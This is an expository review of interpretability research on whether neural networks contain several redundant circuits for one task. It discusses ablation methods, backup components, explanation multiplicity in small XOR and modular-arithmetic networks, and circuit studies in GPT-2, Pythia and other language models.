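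### When adding a part breaks a circuit

The rule that every breaking set overlaps every sufficient set assumes that adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a test with this property monotonic, and give an example of a network where this property fails. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Part 1 outputs x₂, parts 2 and 3 each output x₁, parts 4 and 5 each output x₁ XOR x₂ (which is 1 if exactly one input is 1), and part 6 always outputs 0. The network outputs the XOR of all six, which equals x₂.

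Part 1 can produce the right output alone, and so can parts 2 and 4 together, or parts 3 and 5 together. These three circuits share no parts, and each passes the isolation test. Removing any one circuit breaks the network because the other two cancel each other out, but the output is right again if a second circuit is also removed.

Such cancellation can also make a search miss a smaller circuit that works, if the search removes one part at a time and stops when every further removal does harm. The circuit made of parts 1, 2 and 3 fails if it loses any one of them, but works if it loses both 2 and 3. Yavuz's first test for minimal subsets had this weakness because it checked only the removal of single neurons. Yavuz later corrected it to check every smaller subset.

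For monotonic tests, Hadad and colleagues prove that a one-at-a-time search always ends at a minimal sufficient set. They also prove that the smallest group of parts that includes a member of every breaking set is the smallest possible circuit. A search can therefore work from small breaking sets, which are often quicker to find.

### What to write in place of a removed part

The experimenter also has to decide what the rest of the network receives in place of a removed part. *Thinking Sparks!*, a 2025 study of reasoning models, explains that zero ablation removes both the part's average activity and its variation around that average, while mean ablation removes only the variation. Resampling ablation substitutes the part's activity from a run on another question, so the variation comes from that question instead.

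How much the choice between zero and mean ablation matters depends on the network. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the damage from each in several language models. In five of them, the average activations were close to zero, and the damage from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher. In GPT-2, whose average activations are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

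Resampling can hide a spare circuit, as it does in the network with two identical clock adders. Each copy gives the right hour 5 points and every other hour none. Suppose the right answer is 2 o'clock, and the experimenter replaces one copy's activity with its activity from a question whose answer is 9 o'clock. That copy now gives 5 points to 9 o'clock and the intact copy gives 5 points to 2 o'clock, so the two answers tie. The intact copy is a complete circuit, but it fails the test because the resampled copy gives a wrong answer just as many points.

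Each method can also make the opposite mistake.

| Replacement | Can hide a second circuit | Can create the appearance of one |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | by removing a constant that the second circuit needs | by switching on a part that is inactive in normal runs |
| Averages | by producing a state that never occurs in normal runs | by preserving the answer, if the averaged questions are too similar |
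| Values from another question | by adding points to that question's answer | by preserving whatever the two questions have in common |

The main danger of replacing a part's activity with zeros is removing a constant, as with the encoding of the "=" symbol in the network of Nanda and colleagues. A separate problem is a backup that switches on when the other part is inactive. Zeros would trigger it, but averages might not, because the other part would still appear active.

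Averages over all questions work well for modular addition, because the waves average out to zero and only the constants remain. But the average of the points on a circle is its centre, where none of the numbers lie, and neurons that also serve other circuits may respond unusually to it. Averaging over too few questions is worse. If every question in the average has the answer 2 o'clock, the average still gives 2 o'clock 5 points, so the experimenter has removed nothing. Yavuz initially included the tested question in the average, and later switched to a separate set of questions.

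Resampling is misleading when the original and replacement questions are too similar. In the network that combines remainders by 3 and by 4, suppose the experimenter replaces the activity of the part for remainders by 3, always with its activity on a question whose answer is three hours later. The remainder by 3 is still correct, so the other part seems to compute the hour alone. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example from language models, swapping a question about Angela Merkel for one about Joe Biden reveals the parts that deal with the particular leader, but not those that register only that the answer is a country.

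Hadad and colleagues measured how much circuits depend on the values that replace the removed parts of the network. In small image classifiers, they searched for circuits by replacing those parts with either zeros or averages. They then let the removed parts take any values that the network could produce for a continuous range of inputs. Only 38 to 58% of the circuits found with zeros, and 33 to 63% of those found with averages, were guaranteed to keep matching the network. A search that checked this guarantee at each step found circuits of similar size that always passed, but it took between three minutes and an hour and a half per circuit instead of less than a second.

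### Parts that adjust to damage

Some parts react to the removal of another part without being able to replace it. Suppose that in two networks, part A adds 10 points to the right answer's margin and an unrelated part adds 1. The first network also has a backup, which adds nothing while A is working and 6 points when A is missing. The second instead has a damper, which subtracts 60% of whatever A adds.

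| Network | Margin when intact | Margin without A |
|---|---|---|
| With a backup | 10 + 0 + 1 = 11 | 0 + 6 + 1 = 7 |
| With a damper | 10 − 6 + 1 = 5 | 0 − 0 + 1 = 1 |

Both networks still give the right answer without A, and the margin falls by only 4 in each, although A contributed 10. The other 6 points appear to have been made up, even though the damper computes no answer itself and has only stopped subtracting. Many networks also rescale the activations in a layer to a standard size, which has a similar effect because removing a large part makes the remaining parts count for more.

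A backup and a damper can be told apart by measuring their contributions before and after A is removed. The backup's contribution goes from 0 to 6 points, and the damper's goes from −6 to 0. The change alone can't separate them, because both contributions rise by 6. In isolation, the backup still favours the right answer, while the damper does nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching for such questions, which changes A's output only for one chosen part. Hiding A from the damper alone raises the margin by 6.

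*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for true backups by comparing how much each attention head matters before and after other heads are removed. In GPT-2 small, the resulting ranking of heads was stable under four replacement rules, including all three in the table above.

### Every circuit in a very small network

A network can have many valid explanations even when the experiments are perfect. Méloux and colleagues demonstrated this by training networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. Their main example computes XOR with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

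They searched in two directions. In the circuit-first search, they ran every possible subnetwork by itself and kept those that were right on all the test data. For each one, they looked for ways to interpret every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. An interpretation counted as valid if a cut-off could divide each neuron's activity into 0s and 1s that matched its gate's outputs.

The algorithm-first search started from logical formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that could carry the intermediate steps. Each proposed match was tested by changing an intermediate value, in both the formula and the network, to the one it would have on a different input, and then comparing the outputs. A match was perfect if the outputs always agreed.

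| Search | Result in the main example |
|---|---|
| Circuits with no errors | 85 |
| Interpretations per circuit, on average | 535.8 |
| Interpretations in total | 45,543 |
| Perfect minimal matches for two formulas | 159 |

A second XOR network of the same size had 59 error-free circuits, with 114,230 interpretations in total. For that network, Méloux and colleagues listed all 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain length. Four of these formulas matched the network perfectly, each in two to four places.

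Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. The interpretation counts are lower bounds, because the researchers skipped circuits that used more than 70% of the network. No network had exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates.

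Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' output. Lower training loss did not make the explanations unique, and even untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate had several. So a circuit's perfect fit does not show that training built the mechanism it describes.

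### How many separate mechanisms are there?

The 85 circuits in the XOR network are not necessarily 85 different mechanisms, because many circuits can differ only in connections that don't affect whether they work. If a circuit has six such connections, including or leaving out each one gives 64 circuits with the same core.

At most two of the network's 85 circuits can have entirely separate hidden neurons, because the network has six hidden neurons and every working circuit needs at least three. With the usual activation functions, a neuron's output never falls as its input rises. The output of a circuit with one neuron in each hidden layer can therefore only rise or only fall as a weighted sum of the two inputs grows, and no such function computes XOR.

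Many of the interpretations are also different labels for the same activity. In one circuit of the second network, the same neuron with the same weights counts as "not both inputs are 1" if the cut-off is −0.003, and as "neither input is 1" if the cut-off is 0.321.

The four matching formulas also overlap. Two of them, "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)", are the same computation with the 0s and 1s swapped, and they match the same pairs of neurons. The other two add a redundant step. In all 12 matches that Méloux and colleagues list, the same neuron registers whether both inputs are 1. The other two neurons in its layer both register whether at least one input is 1, and either can replace the other. As far as these matches show, the network has one mechanism with a spare neuron for one step.

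Méloux and colleagues found that the usual standards accept many incompatible descriptions of the same network. This doesn't mean that the network contains many independent mechanisms, which would require separate sets of neurons or directions that each do the task.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues discuss stricter criteria as one response. An explanation could be required to account for the whole network, showing by experiment why the parts it leaves out don't matter. If a network had a spare circuit, this would rule out an explanation that mentions only one of the two circuits. Preferring the smallest circuit is a weaker remedy. One extra neuron is little reason to reject an explanation, and in their experiments this preference did not single out one explanation.

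A pragmatic response is to accept any explanation that lets people predict and control the network. Classical mechanics is a similar case, since its Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different basic entities but make identical predictions. How much this helps depends on the purpose. Any sufficient circuit will do for building a smaller network, but deleting an ability means removing a breaking set, which requires knowing about every spare circuit.

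Researchers can also look for what all the valid descriptions share, such as the neuron that appears in all 12 matches. Schiffman similarly looks for a core that recurs across networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* treats different but interchangeable circuits as members of one class, and distinguishes this interchangeability from compensation after damage.

Circuits found for the same task sometimes have little in common. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran a circuit search on one language task in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of settings from published work. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the selection rule. A typical pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections, and their behaviour agreed hardly more often than chance. The most common result placed the mechanism mainly in early layers, and the next most common placed it in late layers. These circuits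 are not simply one mechanism under different names, but many could be products of the settings rather than real mechanisms. For a fixed circuit size, their descriptions were still more consistent than those of random circuits.

### What a single seed can hide

The random seed sets the starting weights or the order and choice of training examples, and a result from one seed may not hold for another. Ootani (2026) studied this in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, using a transformer with only 11,856 weights that had been lightly pretrained on text. The tasks were modular arithmetic with moduli up to 10, and a run counted as successful if it reached 70% accuracy on unseen questions.

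Ootani trained the network on addition modulo 10 with 300 seeds, running each seed once with one processor thread and once with four. The number of threads changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. This rounding difference changed the outcome for 49 seeds. One seed fell from 80% accuracy to zero, and another rose from 25% to 100%. But the total number of successes was similar, with 74 on one thread and 81 on four. Switching from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor changed the outcome for 19 of 100 seeds, but the number of successes only went from 86 to 85.

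In early runs, changing the thread count or using a graphics processor appeared to suppress grokking, but both effects disappeared when Ootani compared many seeds in pairs. Another early conclusion, that the network could not learn to compute ab + cd modulo 10, was also wrong. The network failed with all ten seeds when trained on about 8% of the possible questions, but it learned the task almost perfectly from 40%. Ootani groups this error with the seed problems, but using ten seeds had not prevented it, so researchers need to vary the settings too.

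Ootani trained 42 networks on addition modulo 7 and 42 on addition modulo 10, and found no clean circles in the encodings, even in networks that generalized. The logits of successful networks had a stronger wave pattern, though part of this pattern follows automatically from giving correct answers to a repeating problem. A search that started only from circles in the encodings would have missed whatever method these networks used.

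Ootani did not count circuits, so nobody knows whether rounding also affects how many a network ends up with.

### A procedure for a new task

These results suggest the following procedure for a new algorithmic task.

1. Choose a task with few enough inputs to test them all. Decide beforehand what accuracy and what margin count as success.
2. Train at least ten networks with different seeds, on the same device and with the same number of threads. Repeat this with different amounts of data and weight decay, and report the failures as well.
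3. Propose parts. For arithmetic, a Fourier transform of the neurons and logits may reveal frequency clusters. For other tasks, Schiffman's method can rank directions. Put all leftover neurons into a part of their own, so that no unexamined helper stays in place. About twelve parts are still few enough to test every subset.
4. Measure how much each part contributes to the logits in the intact network, so that backups don't pass for circuits in normal use.
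5. Remove every subset, once with averages and once with values from other questions. Record accuracy and margins, and repeat the tests with random groups of neurons of the same sizes.
6. List the minimal sufficient and breaking sets, and look for sufficient sets with no part in common. Measure their overlap in neurons and in directions.
7. If two sets appear separate, shuffle their neurons between them at random. If the shuffled sets work equally well, the network probably has one mechanism with spare neurons.
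8. Compare what the remaining candidates compute. Two circuits with low margins on different questions are not exact copies. If they have the same intermediate values on every question, they are probably two copies of one algorithm.
9. Repeat steps 3 to 8 for every seed, and report the share of networks with more than one separate circuit. Ten seeds give only a rough estimate. If three of ten networks have two such circuits, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 11 to 60%.

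## Do pretrained language models carry several circuits for the same task?

Pretrained language models contain many small subnetworks that can each do the same task when everything else is switched off. It is much less clear that these are separate mechanisms, because removing one usually breaks the task even when most of another remains.

### Backup heads

The earliest evidence of backup components comes from GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how it performs indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a ring to" with the right name, Anna. They found name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, and backup name-mover heads, which do little until an experimenter ablates the main ones. In 2023, Thomas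 McGrath and colleagues described a similar response, which they named the hydra effect, in which one component compensates for the loss of an important head or layer.

Later studies looked for whole circuits instead of single backup heads, and often compared them by their overlap. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) found that circuits from a fast automatic search sometimes failed to reproduce the model's behaviour even though they shared many components with a circuit found by hand. Overlap was a better guide between different tasks, where it accounted for about 74% of the variance in how well one task's circuit worked on another. The studies from 2026 look at several circuits for the same task.

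### Two circuits with 4% overlap

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits that do the same task but overlap as little as possible. They treated GPT-2 small as a graph of about 32,500 connections, each carrying one component's output to a later component. An optimizer learned which connections to keep, and the others carried zeros. The search rewarded correct answers, few connections, and completeness, meaning that the rest of the network should fail without the circuit. A second search also penalized connections in the first circuit.

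| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the network without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

Circuits A and B share 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46. Each circuit includes around 70% of all components, and the overlap in components is 64%, so A and B differ mainly in how they connect them.

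The results were similar for eight other sets of prompts, mostly about grammar, with overlaps of 5 to 11% and accuracies above 91%. The penalty explains part of the low overlap, since two searches for the name task without it, differing only in random seed, overlapped by 18.5%. But 20 searches with the penalty did not reveal a large common core. Only 11 connections appeared in every circuit, and the average accuracy was 99.6%.

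Chen and colleagues conclude that the circuits are all active in normal operation, unlike backups. The last row of the table makes this doubtful. Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 connections in place, yet the network does no better than guessing between the two names. A and B therefore pass the isolation test but fail the removal test. Perhaps both circuits need some of the 96 connections they share, so removing A also disables B. Or perhaps the connections outside both circuits interfere with B, as in the earlier XOR example where adding parts broke a working circuit. Removing only the 1,062 connections unique to A would help distinguish these explanations. One would also need to measure what each circuit contributes in the unmodified network, since the isolation test sets about 96% of the connections to zero.

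How much circuits vary also depends on how much they have to reproduce. For the name task, a circuit only has to score the right name above the other one. With a different search method, the lowest overlap between any two circuits was 6% when they were judged on the task's answers, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

### The three-connection circuit

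Chen and colleagues next looked for the smallest set of connections that could still do the name task. They started from the 11 connections their circuits had in common and found three that are enough to reach 86.7% accuracy. These form a path from the input to the output through the first block of neurons and one attention head in layer 10.

The wiring suggests this circuit uses a shortcut. Two of a head's inputs determine which words it attends to, and a third determines what it copies from them. Only the third is connected here, so the head can't select words by their content and has to average over the whole prompt. That average includes the wrong name twice and the right name once. A circuit that favours the rarer name would do well on the task without representing who gave something to whom.

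Removing any one of the three connections from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%. Although this pattern resembles that of the earlier network in which any two of three parts were enough, these connections lie on a single path, so removing a second should have little further effect. Once the head's connection to the output is removed, for example, its input from the first neuron block can affect the answer only through the few components after that head. Yet removing that input as well lowers accuracy by another 68 percentage points. This measurement should be repeated before it is used as evidence of redundancy.

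In a more informative experiment, Chen and colleagues excluded all three connections from the search and found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole name task. But when they divided the prompts by whether the first or second name is repeated, they found sparse working circuits for each half. The alternatives are therefore partial circuits, each suited to one word order. Gabriel Franco and colleagues (2026) similarly found that the circuits for individual name prompts fall into families that follow the sentence template.

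### A counting argument

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect many circuits with low overlap. Suppose each connection adds a fixed amount to the logits for each prompt, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its connections' effects. If there are more possible circuits than distinguishable sums, some circuits must have nearly the same sum. If the margin is large enough, those circuits give the same answers.

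The proof guarantees a match only if there are more circuits than possible combinations of effects across the prompts. It uses a simplified graph with one removable connection for each head and each neuron block, which gives 12 × 13 = 156 connections for GPT-2 small and about 6 × 10⁴⁵ ways to choose half of them. If a circuit's effect on one prompt can take 100 distinguishable values, 23 prompts allow 10⁴⁶ combinations, which is too many for the proof to guarantee a match. A graph with 32,500 connections allows more prompts, but each additional prompt still multiplies the number of combinations.

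The argument also shows only that two circuits agree with each other. The theorem separately assumes that each circuit's logits stay close to the full model's, which is much of what it would need to prove.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* interprets similar variety as many descriptions of one mechanism. The researchers used a copying task. The prompt contains a sequence of unrelated words such as A B C D, then ten other words, then A B C again, and the model has to continue with D. They sorted the words into four bands by how common they are in the training text, which gave four conditions, and added a fifth with words from all bands. They extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, or 75 circuits in total.

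In the largest model, circuits from the same band overlapped by 39% on average and circuits from different bands by 37%. These structural differences hardly affected performance. A circuit extracted from one sample of a band was 99 to 102% as accurate on another sample as on its own. Connections that appeared in only one condition did not work alone, but adding them to the connections common to all five conditions raised accuracy in every band. The gain in other bands was 81 to 97% of the gain in the band they came from. In all but the smallest model, connections present in at least three conditions recovered nearly all of a circuit's accuracy.

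To check that these tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first symbol of the prompt determined whether the network should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorized table. Ablations confirmed that six networks used different components for the two rules. The circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 21%, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

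This control shows that the tests can separate mechanisms for different tasks. The transfer test could not distinguish two complete mechanisms for the same task from one, since each would work on every band. The removal results are better evidence of whether a second mechanism exists. With the circuit's connections removed, accuracy was zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and at most 0.44% for the other six. This is evidence against a second complete mechanism, unless the removal also disrupted it.

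*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* distinguishes three sources of variety: unstable searches, several minimal circuits within one mechanism, and real redundancy in the model. It concedes that only targeted ablation of several circuits would give specific evidence for redundancy. It also cites a promising 2024 study, in which Subhabrata Dutta and colleagues found that when Llama-2 7B reasons step by step, several pathways write the answer at the same time. The pathways take the answer from different parts of the text, such as the question, the worked examples and the reasoning so far. They would count as separate generalizing circuits only if each gave right answers alone.

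### Subsets of twelve neurons

Besides the questions about capital cities, Yavuz tested questions that take two steps to answer. These were inspired by a demonstration in which Goodfire, an interpretability company, removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B and changed the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from Scar to Simba. Yavuz wanted to know how many neurons such a change requires.

One of the 20 questions asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, so the model has to get from the tower to France and then to Paris. For each question that a model answered correctly, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote their activations with values from the first-step question. Across three models with 1 billion to 1.7 billion weights, the preferred answer switched to the first-step answer (France in this example) in 28 of 32 cases. Overwriting 12 random neurons never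 had this effect.

Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The smallest subset that switched the answer had between one and eight neurons, depending on the question and the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets that shared no neurons could each switch the answer. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original margin was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz calls this finding exploratory, because the cut-off of 4 came from looking at one model's results.

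These subsets are alternatives in a different sense from the circuits of Chen and colleagues. Each subset is enough to displace the right answer, so it is closer to a breaking set than to a sufficient one. If either of two separate groups can break a computation, the computation depends on both, so neither can replace the other.

The link with confidence may also be simple arithmetic, since the neurons' effects roughly added up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin starts at 2.8, any six neurons can switch the answer, so the 12 can be split into two separate sets that each switch it. If the margin starts at 4, it takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must overlap, even though the number of mechanisms is the same.

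### The same components for different tasks

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* asks whether a circuit describes a whole task and whether it belongs to that task alone. It covers six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions, in five models with about 2 to 4 billion weights. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers selected the 10% of parts with the highest importance scores. A task's circuit consists of the parts selected for at least half of its prompts. For each model, they built one circuit per task with each of two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, so each cell below has two values.

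| Parts | Share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit rather than another task's |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and blocks of neurons | 89%, 78% | 0.7, 5.4 points |
| Single neurons | 4%, 5% | 29.4, 26.8 points |

Circuits made of large components are consistent across prompts but hardly specific to a task. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them blocks of neurons. Circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task, but few of their neurons recur across prompts.

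Changing the scoring method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average component overlap of 23%, while EAP-IG's circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 56%. The amount of overlap is therefore weak evidence about whether two circuits work the same way.

### Where the studies conflict

The studies agree that one extracted circuit is not the only description of how a model does a task. Chen and colleagues interpret the different circuits as competing mechanisms, while *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes them as interchangeable samples of a single mechanism. Their measurements conflict less than their conclusions, because in both studies the task fails when one circuit is removed, and neither shows that a complete second circuit remains.

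The two studies also test circuits differently, so a circuit in one would often not count as a circuit in the other. Chen and colleagues replace the rest of the network with zeros and require the circuit to choose between two answers. In the copying study, circuits have to produce the exact next word, but the rest of the network keeps its activity from a run on an altered prompt. When that study's researchers replaced this activity with zeros, the performance of circuits in the three largest Pythia models fell to near chance.

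The high consistency in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* seems to contradict the tiny common core that Chen and colleagues found. Much of the difference arises because one study looks at whole components and the other looks at connections.

### Addition in language models

Arithmetic is the task that most closely links language models to the small networks. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark argue that several language models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles, and add them with a version of the Clock. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. In principle, they are partly redundant. The circle of period 10 gives the last digit of a sum, but so do the circles of periods 2 and 5 together, because the remainders on division by 2 and 5 determine the last digit.

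*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes two parallel pathways that one of the company's Claude models uses to add two-digit numbers. One estimates the sum, and the other computes its last digit. For 36 + 59, the first might narrow the sum to the range 90 to 99, and the second gives a last digit of 5, which leaves only 95.

These pathways are complementary, like the remainders by 3 and by 4 in the clock example. The size estimate alone leaves ten candidates, and the last digit alone leaves up to 18, since the sum of two two-digit numbers lies between 20 and 198. The last-digit pathway would be only a partial circuit even if it were perfectly precise, whereas a single frequency can in principle solve addition modulo a prime.

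Addition is also the exception in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. For each pair of tasks, the researchers considered only components selected for every prompt and separated those in both circuits from those in only one. Removing the components found only in addition's circuit reduced accuracy on addition by 95%, but on the other tasks by 25%. For the other tasks, removing such components reduced accuracy on the remaining tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more. The models evidently had no second complete addition circuit that could take over. But this test removes whole heads and blocks of neurons, so it would also disable a second addition circuit that runs through the same components.

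### Removing a behaviour

Removing one circuit for a behaviour may not remove the behaviour, because another route or a backup may take over. The choice of prompts can hide such a route. If someone excluded the three-connection core and tested only the mixed name task, they could conclude that nothing useful remained, even though each word order still has a working circuit.

The removal results in these studies are more reassuring than this suggests, since accuracy usually collapses. But Chen and colleagues' search favors circuits whose removal causes this collapse, so their figures don't measure how often an arbitrary sufficient circuit is also necessary. A collapse on one set of prompts also doesn't guarantee a collapse on others.

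A better test would remove the circuit and then search the remaining network for another one, separately for each kind of prompt. It should also measure the damage to unrelated tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* warns that editing whole components may affect many behaviours because tasks share so many components. The warning applies less to methods that change particular directions in the activations.

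### Why modular addition may be a poor guide

The small networks use all their weights for one task, and experimenters often continue training long after the network has solved it. In Schiffman's experiments, the number of frequencies grew mostly in that period. A language model has to fit a very large number of tasks into its weights, which leaves less room for extra circuits that do the same task.

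Modular addition also divides naturally into frequencies, and it has few enough inputs that researchers can test every one. The name task has no such natural division, and the circuits researchers find depend on the search method, the unit of analysis and the sample of prompts. Language tasks also allow shortcuts, such as favouring the name that appears less often. Testing every input would expose these shortcuts.

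The number of alternative circuits may grow with model size. In the copying study, the connections common to all five conditions recovered 71% of the circuit's accuracy in the smallest Pythia model but only 14% in the largest. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes this as consistent with more redundant pathways in larger models. However, the largest model's graph also has about 60 times as many connections as the smallest's, so a search can describe the same mechanism in many more ways.
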